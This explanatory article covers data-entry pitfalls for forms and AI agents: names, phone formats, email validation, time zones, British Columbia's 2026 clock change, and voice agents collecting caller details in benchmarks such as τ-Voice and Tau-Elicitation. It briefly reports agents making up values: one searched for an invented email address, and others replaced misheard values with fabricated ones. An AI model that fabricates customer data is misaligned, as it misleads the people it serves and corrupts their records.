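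People with no fixed address may live in a hostel, on a boat or with a series of friends. More flexible address fields help them only a little, because they may have nothing to enter. Usually a form can ask for something narrower than a home address. A shop needs somewhere to send the parcel, which could be a friend's flat or a collection point, so more people can answer "Where should we deliver this?" than "What is your address?" A clinic may need to know the patient's area and how to reach them, and it could offer a "no fixed address" box and then ask for those two things. A company that sells only downloads may not need to ask for a street.

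### Phone numbers stored as text

A database column for phone numbers is commonly a required, unique integer, often with a check for exactly ten digits. This assumes that everyone has a phone number, that no two people share one, that every phone number has ten digits, and that a phone number is a numeric value.

The most useful alternative format is E.164, the international standard. A number in this format starts with a plus sign, followed by a country calling code of one to three digits and the rest of the number, up to 15 digits in all. The London number 020 7946 0000 becomes +442079460000. An integer column would lose the plus sign, and the ten-digit check would reject the number. Germany has assigned numbers longer than 15 digits, so Google lets its library store up to 17 digits after the country code.

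The London number lost its first zero in the conversion, but in Italy the zero has been part of the number since 1998, so it stays. Google gives the example of (01) 2345, which callers abroad dial as +39012345. Programmers who see cases like the London number are tempted to remove the zero from every number, which breaks Italian numbers, but always keeping it would break British ones.

Replacing the plus sign with 00 is another common shortcut. It works only where 00 is the prefix for international calls, so it fails in Japan, where the prefix is 010. Without a plus sign, a program may be unable to identify the country code. Germany's code, 49, is also a German area code, so the first two digits of a number could be either. Typing the full international number, with the plus sign, avoids this ambiguity.

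A check that allows "digits" can also mean different things in different parts of one program. In Egypt, people often write phone numbers in Arabic digits (٠١٢٣). The symbol `\d`, which stands for any digit in a pattern, matches these in Python but not in JavaScript. A web page that checks numbers in JavaScript could therefore reject one that its Python server would accept.

Making the phone number column unique excludes the second member of any household that shares a phone. It also makes the number look like a safe way to identify a person, although phone companies give old numbers to new customers. If a service lets people reset a password by text message, a number's new owner might be able to open the previous owner's account. A safer design identifies each account by an internal ID, allows several accounts to have the same phone number, and periodically prompts people to confirm that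 their number is current.

People who have no phone, or can't use one for calls, need another way to sign up. A landline usually can't receive text messages, so a service that sends codes can offer a voice call. The record needs separate columns for the number as the user typed it, the E.164 version if the program can work it out, and the date somebody last confirmed the number. Google advises against storing whether a number is valid or mobile, because both can change.

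Using libphonenumber is much better than writing a pattern, but a number it counts as valid may not belong to anybody. It counts a number as valid if the number is in a range from which phone companies can freely assign numbers. A program can learn whether anybody has the number only by calling or texting it. The library also has a function, `isValidNumberForRegion`, that checks a number against a country. According to the library's FAQ, this function should be used "Rarely!", because many people keep a phone number from a country where they no longer live. If an agent chose the function for its reassuring name, its code could reject a customer with a valid Jersey number who signed up as British.

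The library also silently corrects some typing errors. For example, it ignores the stray letter in +1 412 535 c0000. This is probably what the user wanted, but the change is another reason to keep the original text.

### Email patterns and what examples leave out

The email address o'brien@example.com is valid, but many validation patterns reject the apostrophe. A simple rule is to require an @ with something on either side and then send a message with a link to confirm the address. The message also catches a misspelt address that has the correct form, which no pattern can do.

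In *Is Reuse All You Need?*, Çakar, Burmane and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to produce regular expressions, with email addresses and phone numbers among the examples. They collected 55,137 patterns from software packages and an online library, each with example strings that the pattern should or should not match, and tested the three approaches on a sample of about 11,000. Language models wrote new patterns from the examples, with up to three chances to correct a failure. Synthesisers, which are conventional programs, constructed patterns by systematic search. The third approach was to look for an existing pattern in a database of 334,716. The table gives the average share of example strings that the best tool of each kind handled correctly. In a full match the pattern has to fit the whole value, as in a form, and in a partial match it finds a piece of a longer text.

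| Approach | Full match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written (o3-mini) | 97.11% | 74.88% |
| Reused from existing code | 98.11% | 65.13% |
| Synthesised (RFixer) | 88.00% | 55.88% |

Reuse did slightly better than the best model on the kind of task that matters for forms. These models are nearly two years old, and current ones would probably do better. But the scores cover only the strings in the examples, and the email task had just 13 of those. Çakar and colleagues also generated more strings to compare each new pattern with the developer's own. On full matches, the patterns from o3-mini gave the same result as the developer's about 65% of the time. The extra strings were designed to test edge cases, so the patterns would disagree less often on ordinary input, but unusual names and addresses are edge cases.

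The developer's pattern can also be wrong. In the phone example, the reference pattern accepts an optional country code of one or two digits and then ten digits in groups of three, three and four. Ireland's code has three digits, so a correctly written Irish number fails. A model that reproduced the pattern perfectly would get full marks, but its output would contain the same false assumption about phone numbers. Reusing old patterns has the same weakness, and 94% of developers do this, according to a survey that Çakar and colleagues cite.

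### Evidence from models and agents

Nobody appears to have measured how often current coding agents require a surname, store postcodes as integers or offer only two genders, or how much project instructions change this. There is older evidence from court forms, newer evidence from difficult tasks in other languages, and some research on bias in generated code.

*Weaving Pathways for Justice with GPT* (Steenhuis, Colarusso and Willey, 2023) reports two of these faults. A team of lawyers and programmers at Suffolk University in Boston used GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo to turn court documents into online interviews for people without a lawyer. In one experiment, a model wrote questions for name-change forms from 12 jurisdictions and guessed the data type of each answer. It often classified phone numbers as numeric, so the form accepted 5555555 but not 555-5555. It also classified ZIP codes as numeric,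 which removed the leading zeros from those in Massachusetts. The paper gives no frequency for either error, and the models are now outdated.

Steenhuis and colleagues also tried having a model check each answer while the user filled in the form. It sensibly rejected "how is the weather today?" as a full name. But they worried that it would refuse unusual address lines or a name such as X, which was a reasonable concern for a form whose purpose is to record a new name. They gave up the idea because of the cost and the risk of offending people.

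The closest test of more recent agents is *Terminal-Bench-LILT*. Native speakers of ten languages, including Arabic, Czech, Japanese and Turkish, wrote 300 programming tasks based on problems from their own countries. The instructions leave out anything a local programmer would take for granted, and the tests use new inputs to check whether the code handles it. Kim and colleagues ran six models five times on each task. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 63.1% of its attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed about half as many.

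One category, text handling, includes comparing usernames and passwords. The three best models scored lowest in this category, passing between 53% and 56% of attempts. One of its tasks is to find duplicate registrations in a Turkish customer database, which requires handling the dotted and dotless i correctly. Across all six models, fewer than a third of the attempts succeeded. The category has only 18 tasks, though, and some involve other things, such as document search.

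A failure rate of over a third is less alarming here than it would be for an ordinary sign-up form, because Kim and colleagues selected people who could write tasks that challenge language models. Newer models are also likely to score higher. The experiments with instructions are more informative than the overall score. Translating the instructions into English changed the pass rate by at most seven percentage points, so the agents apparently failed because they didn't know the local rule or didn't think to apply it, not because they misunderstood the request.

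Agents also have trouble loosening existing rules. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) describes a task in which an agent has to revise validation patterns after users complain. Some agents changed the check in the app but missed the one on the server, so the server could still reject input that the app accepted. Others removed all the rules instead of relaxing particular ones. A team that asks an agent to "accept apostrophes in names" should therefore test O'Brien on every screen and on the server.

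*A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) is the nearest research on gender fields. The researchers labelled model-written Python code by hand according to the kind of bias in it. A gender field with only two options would fit their category for lists of options and data structures that leave out or misrepresent a group of people. But they built their collection on a set of programs already known for bias, so it cannot show how often such fields appear in everyday code.

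Most research on bias in generated code tests whether a program treats two people differently when it decides whom to hire or which patient to see first. The researchers have to supply the categories for such a test. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) gives the models two genders and *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives them five, so neither shows which options a model would put in a menu of its own. A designer can avoid most of the problem by first asking whether the shop needs to know anyone's gender. If the shop only wants to write "Dear Ms", the greeting field is enough.

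### Project instructions and standard libraries

Many software projects have an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents read before they start. A team could explain there how to handle names and addresses, so that users don't have to remember to mention people with only one name every time they ask an agent for a form.

Agents do act on these files. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that the naming and structure of later code matched the rules in a project's file, although the teams may already have been writing code that way. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents with such files ran more tests and used the project's own tools more than agents without them, but did not solve more of their tasks. The tests for those tasks did not check how the code handled personal data, so they could have missed improvements there. For example, a form that rejects the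 name O'Brien can pass every test if all the test customers are called Smith.

Short, specific requirements did much better in Dhuri's *Specification Before Generation* (2026). Dhuri gave five leading models 50 programming tasks, once as written and once after a fixed 267-word text. The text contained rules that didn't refer to any particular task, such as never storing money as a floating-point number, which can introduce rounding errors. Automatic checks found fewer defects with the text for all five models, by 0.16 to 0.70 per task, and the model with the worst defaults improved most. When the two versions of a task differed, the one with the text was better 95 times out of 100. A security scanner unrelated to the rules found 11 serious or moderate problems with the text and 53 without it.

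The experiment used single answers from models rather than the work of agents, and the tasks involved money, time, repeated requests and access. The main checks tested for what the text required, so the results mostly show that models follow clear rules. That is encouraging for a rule like "store postcodes as text", which is just as short and easy to check.

Models will probably follow a bad rule too. Dhuri's text tells them to refuse any input that fails validation and to read unclear requirements in the strictest way that fits the task. That is sensible for payments, but on a sign-up form, a model that took it literally might well write the letters-only pattern. Dhuri didn't test this, but a team that copies such a text into its project should add that names are an exception.

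The file should contain only a few rules about personal data. Dhuri cites research in which agents followed structural requirements less well as the requirements accumulated, so pasting in all 40 of McKenzie's items is probably not the best approach. A design decision such as "Use one `full_name` column and store it as typed" is more useful than a reminder such as "Remember that not everyone has a surname", because it specifies what to build and a reviewer can quickly check whether the agent built it. It also helps to give the reason for a rule. An agent that later adds invoices is more likely to get them right if the file explains that some customers have only one name. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which 74% of the directives in such files gave no reason.

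Standard libraries reduce the number of rules an agent has to know. In *Terminal-Bench-LILT*, GPT-5.5 passed 71% of attempts at text conversion, which has good libraries, and 53% of attempts at text handling, where the default tools often produce wrong results. Kim and colleagues suspect that the libraries explain the gap, though the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

A set of finished questions is the equivalent of a library for whole forms. The team at Suffolk University already had one for common items such as names and addresses, and had tested the name questions with users. After seeing what the models did with phone numbers and ZIP codes, Steenhuis and colleagues concluded that the tool should use these questions wherever possible and leave a model to draft only the unusual ones, with a person reviewing the result. A coding agent could work the same way, taking the name field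 from the project's collection and writing only what is new. The agent would then repeat any mistakes made by the collection's designers. If the name field requires a surname, for example, every form the agent builds will require one too.

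## Dates, clocks and time zones

A shop's database also records when each order arrived and when the courier is due. Code that handles dates and times works on most days of the year, but it tends to fail on the two nights when clocks change, or after a government changes its time zone rules. Few programmers test for either case.

### Offsets, zones and daylight saving

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is the reference for the world's clocks, and it doesn't change with the seasons. An offset is the difference between local time and UTC. New York's offset is UTC−5 in winter, so noon there is 17:00 UTC. Under daylight saving, clocks go forward in spring and back in autumn, so New York's offset is UTC−4 in summer.

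A time zone is the set of offsets a region uses and the dates on which they change. Programs refer to a zone by a name such as America/New_York and look up its rules in the time zone database, a public record kept under the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). An offset can't replace a zone, because two places can share an offset for only part of the year. New York and Bogotá have the same offset in January but are an hour apart in July.

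Simple rules about offsets have exceptions too. Kathmandu is at UTC+5:45, and Lord Howe Island, off Australia, moves its clocks by only half an hour. Ireland legally defines its winter time as standard time minus one hour. Doubrovkine (2026) describes how this broke a Ruby library that expresses time differences in words. The library relied on Ruby's test for whether daylight saving was in force. For Dublin, the test could return different results for the same instant, depending on how the program had created the value, and the library reported a one-minute gap as "less than 1 second". Comparing the offsets would have been safer, because they were the same in both cases.

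A program that adds time also needs to distinguish elapsed time, which a stopwatch measures, from calendar time, which people mean by "the same time tomorrow". A patient who takes a pill every eight hours needs elapsed time, while a shop that opens at nine every morning needs calendar time. The two give the same answer as long as every day lasts 24 hours.

### Two clock changes in New York

On Sunday 8 March 2026, New York's clocks went forward from 2:00 to 3:00 a.m., so 2:30 did not occur that morning. Some schedulers run a job set for 2:30, such as a backup, as soon as the clock has changed, and others skip it.

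Sunday 8 March lasted 23 hours because the clocks went forward an hour. Adding 24 hours to noon on Saturday therefore gave 13:00 on Sunday, and a reminder meant for noon on Sunday had to go out 23 hours after noon on Saturday.

On 1 November 2026 the clocks went back from 2:00 to 1:00, so 1:30 occurred twice. The first 1:30 was 5:30 UTC (UTC−4) and the second was 6:30 UTC (UTC−5). A record that contains only "1:30" could mean either. If one order arrived at the first 1:50 and another at the second 1:10, sorting them by local time puts the later order first.

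A nurse who works from 22:00 to 6:00 on the night the clocks go back in November is on the ward for nine hours, but a payroll program that subtracts the start time from the finish time pays for eight. When the clocks go forward in March, the same shift lasts seven hours and the program still pays for eight. That extra hour's pay doesn't make up for the missing one if the nurse worked only the November shift.

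### Dates without a zone in Python

Python allows a date and time with no time zone, which programmers call "naive". If a program adds one minute to a naive 1:59 on 8 March, it gets 2:00 and no error. Python can't account for the skipped hour because the value doesn't include New York's time zone. The nurse's shift comes out as eight hours for the same reason.

When a program converts a naive value to UTC, Python assumes the value is in the computer's own time zone. The same code can therefore give results four or five hours apart on a laptop in New York and on a server set to UTC. Tests that run on the server may also miss bugs caused by daylight saving time, since UTC has no skipped or repeated hours.

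Adding the zone is necessary, but it doesn't fix the arithmetic:

```python
from datetime import datetime, timedelta, timezone
from zoneinfo import ZoneInfo

ny = ZoneInfo("America/New_York")
start = datetime(2026, 3, 7, 12, 0, tzinfo=ny)

start + timedelta(hours=24)
# 12:00 on 8 March, which is only 23 hours later

(start.astimezone(timezone.utc) + timedelta(hours=24)).astimezone(ny)
# 13:00 on 8 March, which is 24 hours later
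```

The first calculation adds 24 hours to the clock time and ignores the clock change. This is right for "the same time tomorrow", but a programmer who writes `hours=24` probably wants elapsed time. *Ten Python datetime pitfalls, and what libraries are (not) doing about it* lists this behaviour along with non-existent times that raise no error and ambiguous times that Python resolves by guessing. The article adds that third-party libraries don't address most of the ten pitfalls.

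Some dates, such as birth dates, shouldn't have a time or a time zone. If a web page passes the birth date "1990-05-14" to JavaScript's `Date`, JavaScript reads it as midnight UTC. That is still the evening of 13 May in New York, so a page that displays local time there shows the birth date a day early.

Human programmers often make mistakes with dates and times. *It's About Time* (2025) examined 151 date and time bugs from open-source Python projects, and their fixes. Time zones were the largest cause. Most bugs involved creating a date or time value incorrectly, often because the programmer had misunderstood what a library does by default or in unusual cases. Most were confined to a single function and could be fixed with simple changes to a few lines. Tools that scan code without running it could probably find common kinds of these bugs, according to the study.

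The study covers only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed, so it can't show how often programmers get dates right. It may also miss faults that appear for only one hour a year. But it is a fair guide to the habits in the code that models learn from. The small size of the fixes is encouraging, since a rule such as "Never create a `datetime` without a zone" fits on one line of a project's instruction file.

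### CivilTime-Bench

Models also do clock arithmetic without writing any code, for instance when a customer asks a chatbot what time a call will be in Kathmandu. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, which tests this with 10,500 evaluation questions. A program generated 10,000 of them from templates, and GPT-5 Pro wrote the other 500 to resemble real requests about scheduling, logs and billing. Three people answered those 500 independently and settled any disagreements. The table shows how many of the 500 belong to each of the 11 kinds of task.

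| Task | What the model has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | Add minutes or hours to a local time | 60 |
| Business day | Count forward in working days | 60 |
| Skipped time | Deal with a time that a spring clock change removed | 50 |
| Repeated time | Use the first or second occurrence, as instructed | 50 |
| Ambiguous time | Give both occurrences or decline, as instructed | 50 |
| Date line | Convert times across the international date line | 50 |
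| Relative day | Work out "next Monday" or "two Fridays from now" | 50 |
| Interval | Give the start and end of a period | 40 |
| Constraint | Find, say, the first weekday after the 15th of next month | 40 |
| ISO week | Apply the international system of week numbers | 25 |
| Week start | Find the first day of a week under a given convention | 25 |

The date-line tasks use places such as Honolulu and Kiritimati, where clocks show the same time but the dates are a day apart. Week numbers are difficult around New Year. For example, 1 January 2021 belonged to week 53 of 2020.

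An answer must be a date or week, a time with its offset, a pair of times for an ambiguous hour, an interval, or the word ABSTAIN if no valid time exists under the question's rules. The scoring program ignores small differences in format but otherwise requires an exact match, so an answer that is one minute out scores nothing. The benchmark also defines separate rates for correct and incorrect abstention. The main results tables omit both rates, which would help show whether a model notices an impossible time or makes up an answer.

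The next table gives the percentage of exact matches on the 500 realistic questions. The prompt for the first column contained minimal instructions. The prompt for the second also stated the answer format and the conventions for clock times, and the prompt for the third added eight worked examples of the same kind of task.

| Model | Minimal instructions | Rules restated | Rules and eight examples |
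|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 28.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 20.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No valid run | 28.8 | 42.2 |

The low scores in the first column are partly due to answer format. Only 29% of Qwen's answers were in an accepted form, so most of its errors are weak evidence of how well it handles clock times. GPT-5-nano used an accepted form 96% of the time, so most of its errors were real mistakes about time. It had particular trouble with skipped times.

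Restating the rules helped some models and hurt others, and it lowered the scores of four of the seven models on the template questions. In the clearest case, Phi-4, the share of answers in an accepted form rose from 75% to 98%, but the share that were correct fell from 41% to 36%.

GPT-5-nano's score fell from 76.6% with two examples to 67.8% with eight, but the run with eight examples is missing 88 answers, which the scoring counts as wrong. Counting only questions with an answer, GPT-5-nano got about 82% of 412 right with eight examples and 80% of 478 with two.

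The open models were also fine-tuned (trained further) on 60,011 examples from the templates. The four with usable results scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on new template questions. Three of them also had valid results on the realistic questions, where they scored between 36.6% and 45.2%. Llama and Phi-4 did worse after fine-tuning than with eight examples in the prompt, so they probably learned the templates more than the rules of clock time.

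Part of the gap comes from the benchmark, because the template questions require an ISO week as a week number and the realistic ones require a date. But only 25 of the 500 questions involve ISO weeks, so this difference accounts for at most five points of the 36-to-47-point gap. A larger flaw affects the template questions on ambiguous times. In 964 of the 1,134, the stored answer either gives the same time twice or becomes a single time after the scorer cleans it up. If those times did occur twice, the scorer would mark a model wrong for correctly giving both.

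These scores are more relevant to a cheap model that answers customers' questions about times from memory than to a strong agent with a date library. The models are small and ran no code, and most of them had at most 128 tokens (about 100 words) for an answer, which leaves little room to work through a problem. The correct answers to the template questions came from pytz, a Python library for time zones, so an agent that wrote a few lines of code to call it would avoid most of these errors.

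Finding a time zone bug is closer to a coding agent's work. In *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?*, Mhatre, Nader and colleagues (2025) showed ChatGPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 4 a bug that made pandas, a Python library for data analysis, incorrectly convert times with a time zone into decimal numbers. Llama 4 came closest, identifying the right context and suggesting a workable fix. The other two noticed a problem nearby but couldn't locate the bug. The test covered only one bug and three models that are now old, so it gives little idea of how agents in late 2026 would do.

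### British Columbia stops changing its clocks

A date library needs an up-to-date copy of the time zone rules to give correct local times. In 2026 British Columbia decided to stay on UTC−7 all year, so its clocks would not go back on 1 November. A model that finished training in 2025 can't have learned this. If asked for Vancouver's offset in December, it will probably answer UTC−8, and if it writes that number into a program, updating the library won't correct it.

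The time zone database took a while to include the change. On 1 April, a maintainer wrote on IANA's mailing list (IANA, 2026) that the new rule was ready but that it was prudent to wait to see what nearby regions would do, since the rule would not affect any clocks before November. The rule came out three weeks later, and IANA warned in *2026b release of tz code and data available* (2026) that it would likely cause problems in other software. In July, IANA (2026) announced release 2026c, which put Alberta on permanent UTC−6 and Morocco on permanent UTC.

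The database can also differ from the law. According to IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026), British Columbia's permanent time legally began on 9 March, but the database temporarily dates the change to 1 November because some widely used software can't handle the true date. The offset is UTC−7 under either date, so clocks are right, but a program that checks whether Vancouver was on daylight saving time in July will wrongly get "yes". Moldova has changed its clocks at a different hour since 2022, but the database didn't reflect this until IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026a* (2026).

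A new release then has to reach every copy of the rules, and one program may depend on several. The operating system has a copy, and the programming language, browser and database may each have their own. *Update time zone data files to tzdata release 2026c* (Lane, 2026) updated the files that come with the database PostgreSQL, in versions going back to 14, but each company still has to install the update. Suppose a shop in Vancouver has updated Python but not its database. An order placed at 0:30 on 10 November arrives at 7:30 UTC. Python correctly dates it to 10 November, but the database subtracts eight hours instead of seven and counts it in sales for the 9th.

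An agent can quickly check for an outdated copy of the time zone rules by using Python to look up Vancouver's offset on 1 December 2026. The result should be UTC−7. If it is UTC−8, the rules are older than release 2026b. The agent needs to run this check on the machine where the program will run, since its own test environment may have different rules.

Even a fully updated system can show the wrong time for an appointment made under the old rules. Programmers often recommend storing every time in UTC. Suppose a clinic in Vancouver took this advice and, in February, booked a patient for 9:00 on 10 November. The software expected UTC−8 and stored 17:00 UTC. Under the new rule, 17:00 UTC is 10:00 in Vancouver, so the patient's reminder is an hour late. If the clinic had stored "9:00, America/Vancouver", the software could have recalculated the UTC time after the update.

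Storing UTC is right for past events, such as the arrival of an order. For a future appointment, the program should store the local time and the name of the time zone that governs it. For a video call between London and Vancouver, somebody has to decide which city's zone that is. If it is London's, a 17:00 call stays at 17:00 in London and moves from 9:00 to 10:00 in Vancouver when the time difference shrinks by an hour.

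Canadian organisations expected this kind of trouble. The day before the change, The Canadian Press reported in *B.C.'s new time zone could cause confusion, from calendars to medical appointments* (2026) that two health authorities had told patients to double-check their appointments because the times might have shifted by an hour. Google said that some calendar events might appear an hour late. The head of an IT company said that software updates do not fix invitations with "the previous time zone hard-coded into them", and he also expected problems with door locks and security cameras. The Government of Alberta warned in *It's Alberta time* (2026) that some systems might not update seamlessly. A week later, Deguia (2026) reported in *A confusing week for Calgarians as digital clocks fail to keep up* that some Albertans had woken up unsure what time it was.

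These reports describe ordinary software faults, and none attributes them to an AI agent. But an operations agent that books appointments in Vancouver works with the same calendars. Its model has also learned the old rule, and installing an updated file doesn't change that. The agent should get the offset from a library or the calendar system every time, even when the model gives a confident answer.

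Abbreviations are even less reliable than remembered offsets. The database now uses MST (Mountain Standard Time, UTC−7) for Vancouver in winter. Calgary also used to be on MST in winter, but is now at UTC−6. CST is the assumed abbreviation for Calgary's new time in PostgreSQL's notes, while Alberta's government calls it ABT. A caller from Calgary who asks for "3 p.m. MST" out of habit probably means 3 p.m. Calgary time, but an agent that takes the abbreviation literally would book 4 p.m. It is safer to ask which city the caller is in.

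### Deciding what an impossible time means

An agent can tell from up-to-date time zone rules that 2:30 a.m. didn't exist in New York on 8 March, but not what the owner of the 2:30 backup wanted. There are at least five reasonable ways to handle the skipped time.

| Policy | When the 2:30 job runs |
|---|---|
| Apply the offset from before the change | 3:30 |
| Apply the offset from after the change | 1:30 |
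| Move to the first valid time | 3:00 |
| Skip it | Not that night |
| Refuse | Not until somebody corrects the schedule |

When clocks skip from 2:00 to 3:00, a job may be scheduled for 2:30, which does not exist that day. Python treats it as 3:30 without warning unless the programmer changes a setting called `fold`. That is fine for a backup but too late for a report that has to be ready before a market opens at 3:00, for which 1:30 would be better.

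Repeated times also need a decision. A job that charges customers' cards at 1:30 must run once on 1 November, while one that records a vaccine fridge's temperature every half hour should run at both 1:30s. The schedule looks the same in each case, so the decision has to be based on the job's purpose.

*ev-flow* (2026), a program that generates synthetic data on how people charge electric cars, stores times in UTC. If a user enters a local time that is impossible or ambiguous, it raises an error instead of choosing a time automatically. That suits a researcher at a keyboard, who can correct the entry at once. If an overnight backup job raised the same error, nobody would be there to correct it and the backup would not run.

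CivilTime-Bench specifies in its questions how to handle clock changes, but an owner who types "run the backup at 2:30 every night" has almost certainly never thought about them. For a backup, the agent doesn't need to ask. It can schedule the job for 4:00, when New York's clocks never change, and mention why. If the job charges customers or pays staff, it is worth interrupting the owner with a question about the result: "On the night the clocks go back, should people who work the extra hour be paid for it?"

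## Agents that take down people's details in conversation

A customer who fills in a web form decides which part of their name goes in which box, but on the phone an operations agent has to hear the name correctly and then decide for itself. A wrong record can therefore come from a mishearing or a false assumption, and the two need different fixes.

### One call, step by step

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on simulated calls to a shop, an airline and a phone company. In one call to the shop, a language model with a synthetic voice played Mei Patel, a customer who wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent, Google's Gemini Live, had to find Patel's account by email address, or by name and ZIP code, before it could help.

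The agent first searched for pat.doe@example.com, an address it had made up, and found nothing. It then asked for either an email address or a first name, last name and ZIP code, spelled out. Patel didn't remember the email address and began spelling the name. The agent interrupted after "Mei" and the P of the surname, and Patel then spelled the rest. The agent searched for that name and ZIP code, and the shop's database returned the right account one minute into the call. The agent still failed the task because it never exchanged the puzzle.

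An agent can mishear details only when it turns speech into text. If the agent had written "Patil", the search would probably have found nobody, and spelling the name carefully would have solved the problem.

An agent can also make false assumptions at the other steps. If it asks for a last name, it assumes that the caller has one. When it fills in the fields, it may assume that the first word is the given name, so it puts "Tanaka Tarō", which has the family name first, in the wrong fields. When the search returns one account, the agent may assume that no other customer has that name and ZIP code. Spelling out the name can't fix any of these errors, because the agent heard every letter correctly. It needs to ask a different question or search differently.

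Whether the agent should proceed or refuse after a failed search depends on why the search failed. The instructions in τ-Voice treat every failure as a mishearing. If the agent can't find the account, it must ask the caller to spell things out, for example "first name J, O, H, N last name S, M, I, T, H". It would therefore ask a caller with only one name, such as Sukarno, to spell a surname he doesn't have. If the search still finds nobody after the caller has confirmed the spelling, it would be better to stop asking for letters. The agent could instead try an order number, try the two names in reverse order, or pass the call to a person.

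### Ten kinds of data over the phone

*Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested how well agents take down a single detail. In each of 200 tasks, the agent called a customer whose record was missing a value, asked for it and entered it. The agent could check the value during the call but submit it only once, and only an exact match counted. The tasks covered ten kinds of data, with ten easy and ten hard values of each kind.

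Ray and Barres tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 and two configurations of GPT-Realtime-2, one with minimal reasoning and one with extensive reasoning. Each did every task once on an ordinary line, once with heavy background noise, and once with a caller who interrupted and restarted sentences. A text agent passed all 200 tasks, but the voice agents got the value right in all three conditions on 14 to 41% of tasks, depending on the configuration.

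The table gives the pooled success rates for eight of the ten kinds of data.

| Kind of data | Correct in all three conditions |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60% |
| Phone numbers | 47% |
| Times | 43% |
| Personal names | 30% |
| Codes, such as vehicle identification numbers | 25% |
| Addresses | 10% |
| Email addresses | 8% |
| Medications | 2% |

Dates and phone numbers are easier to take down because callers use a small set of words in a fairly fixed pattern, while a name could be almost any sequence of sounds. Each percentage is based on only 60 pooled results, so the difference between names and codes may be due to chance, but the difference between dates and addresses is not.

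Most errors began when the agent first wrote down a value. That first value was wrong in 69% of cases for GPT-Realtime-2 with more reasoning, 65% for Gemini and 42% for Grok. GPT and Gemini checked about two thirds of their wrong values and half of their right ones, while Grok checked nearly everything.

Agents corrected only 24 to 37% of the errors they checked, often keeping the wrong value or making up a new one. Of 347 values that agents first got wrong, they ended up with the right one in 10% of cases when they made no repair attempt, about 25% when they used either spelling or reading back, and 35% when they used both. Agents chose when to check, so they may have checked harder values more often, and the true benefit could be larger than these figures suggest.

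To find an account by first name, last name and ZIP code, an agent must get all three values right. In a smaller experiment with calls that collected three values each, 75% of the individual values were right, but all three were right in only 53% of calls.

People with rare names probably get worse service even when their names fit every field. On an ordinary line, the agents got 64% of easy values right and 44% of hard ones, and rarer personal names counted as hard. These figures combine all ten kinds of data, so the gap for names alone may be larger or smaller.

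### Spelling and reading back

In the main test, Ray and Barres suggested that the agent check letter by letter when unsure, but left the decision to the agent. They then repeated all the calls with a routine that required the agent to ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back, get a confirmation, and correct any mistake before submitting it. This raised the success rate in all three sound conditions by 14 to 31 percentage points, to between 37 and 54%, and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call.

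On an ordinary line, the gain was 15 to 37 points. The routine took 21 to 28 seconds a call, so each additional correct record took roughly one to three minutes of call time. That is worthwhile for the name on a plane ticket or the email address for a refund, since a mistake could easily take longer to sort out. It is too long for a name used only to greet the caller, and callers get annoyed when an agent confirms everything. A company could require the routine for names, addresses and email addresses, and have the agent just repeat a date.

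Letting a model choose its own strategy and reason more doesn't seem to be a substitute for prescribing a routine. With more reasoning, GPT-Realtime-2's score rose from 15% to 20% when it chose its own strategy, but fell from 45.5% to 38.5% with the prescribed routine.

The simulated caller spelled accurately when asked and corrected every faulty read-back. Real callers are less helpful. *Entity Exchange in the Wild* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested how well 16 language models extracted details from transcripts of 6,387 real calls to contact centres. On average, the models were right 56% of the time when a speaker gave one value and kept to it, but 32% of the time when speakers corrected themselves. They were right 54% of the time for values given in pieces, such as digit by digit, and 31% of the time for values spelled with code words, as in "a as in apple".

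An agent that asks people to spell things will often hear "a as in apple", so it needs to handle this well. But Jain and Kumar's models read finished transcripts and couldn't ask questions, and people may spell this way mainly when a value is hard to hear. The best model was GPT-5.2, which is no longer current. Jain and Kumar also masked personal information, so the results are better evidence about order numbers and pickup times than about names.

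Reading a value back can also fail if the agent mispronounces it. In *Tau-Elicitation*, the caller received the agent's words as text rather than sound, so a garbled letter could not mislead the caller. A separate check found clear speech defects in 2 to 4% of the agents' utterances.

Since a text agent passed every task, it may be simpler to let the caller type. The agent could text a link to a short form while the caller stays on the line. This doesn't work for landlines, and it only prevents mishearings. If the form requires a surname, a caller named only Sukarno still can't complete it.

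### Failed account checks and accents

Mishearing a name does the most damage at the start of a call, when the agent needs it to find the account. In τ-Voice, GPT-5 completed 85% of 278 tasks by text. The three voice agents completed 31 to 51% with clear American speech and 26 to 38% in realistic conditions with noise, interruptions and various accents. Reviewers of 91 failed calls found that the account check was the main bottleneck. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and could then do nothing else for the caller. The reviewers attributed 26 of the 91 failures to transcription, but 29 to faulty reasoning or actions by the agent.

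Accents affected some companies' agents much more than others. When Ray and colleagues changed only the callers' voices on the shop tasks, Google's agent dropped from 45% to 44%, OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, and xAI's from 48% to 30%. These agents date from December 2025 to February 2026.

The new voices differed in more than accent. Arjun Roy, a caller from Dhaka, was meant to sound distracted and far away, and two other callers were in a hurry. Some of the drop may therefore be due to manner or sound quality.

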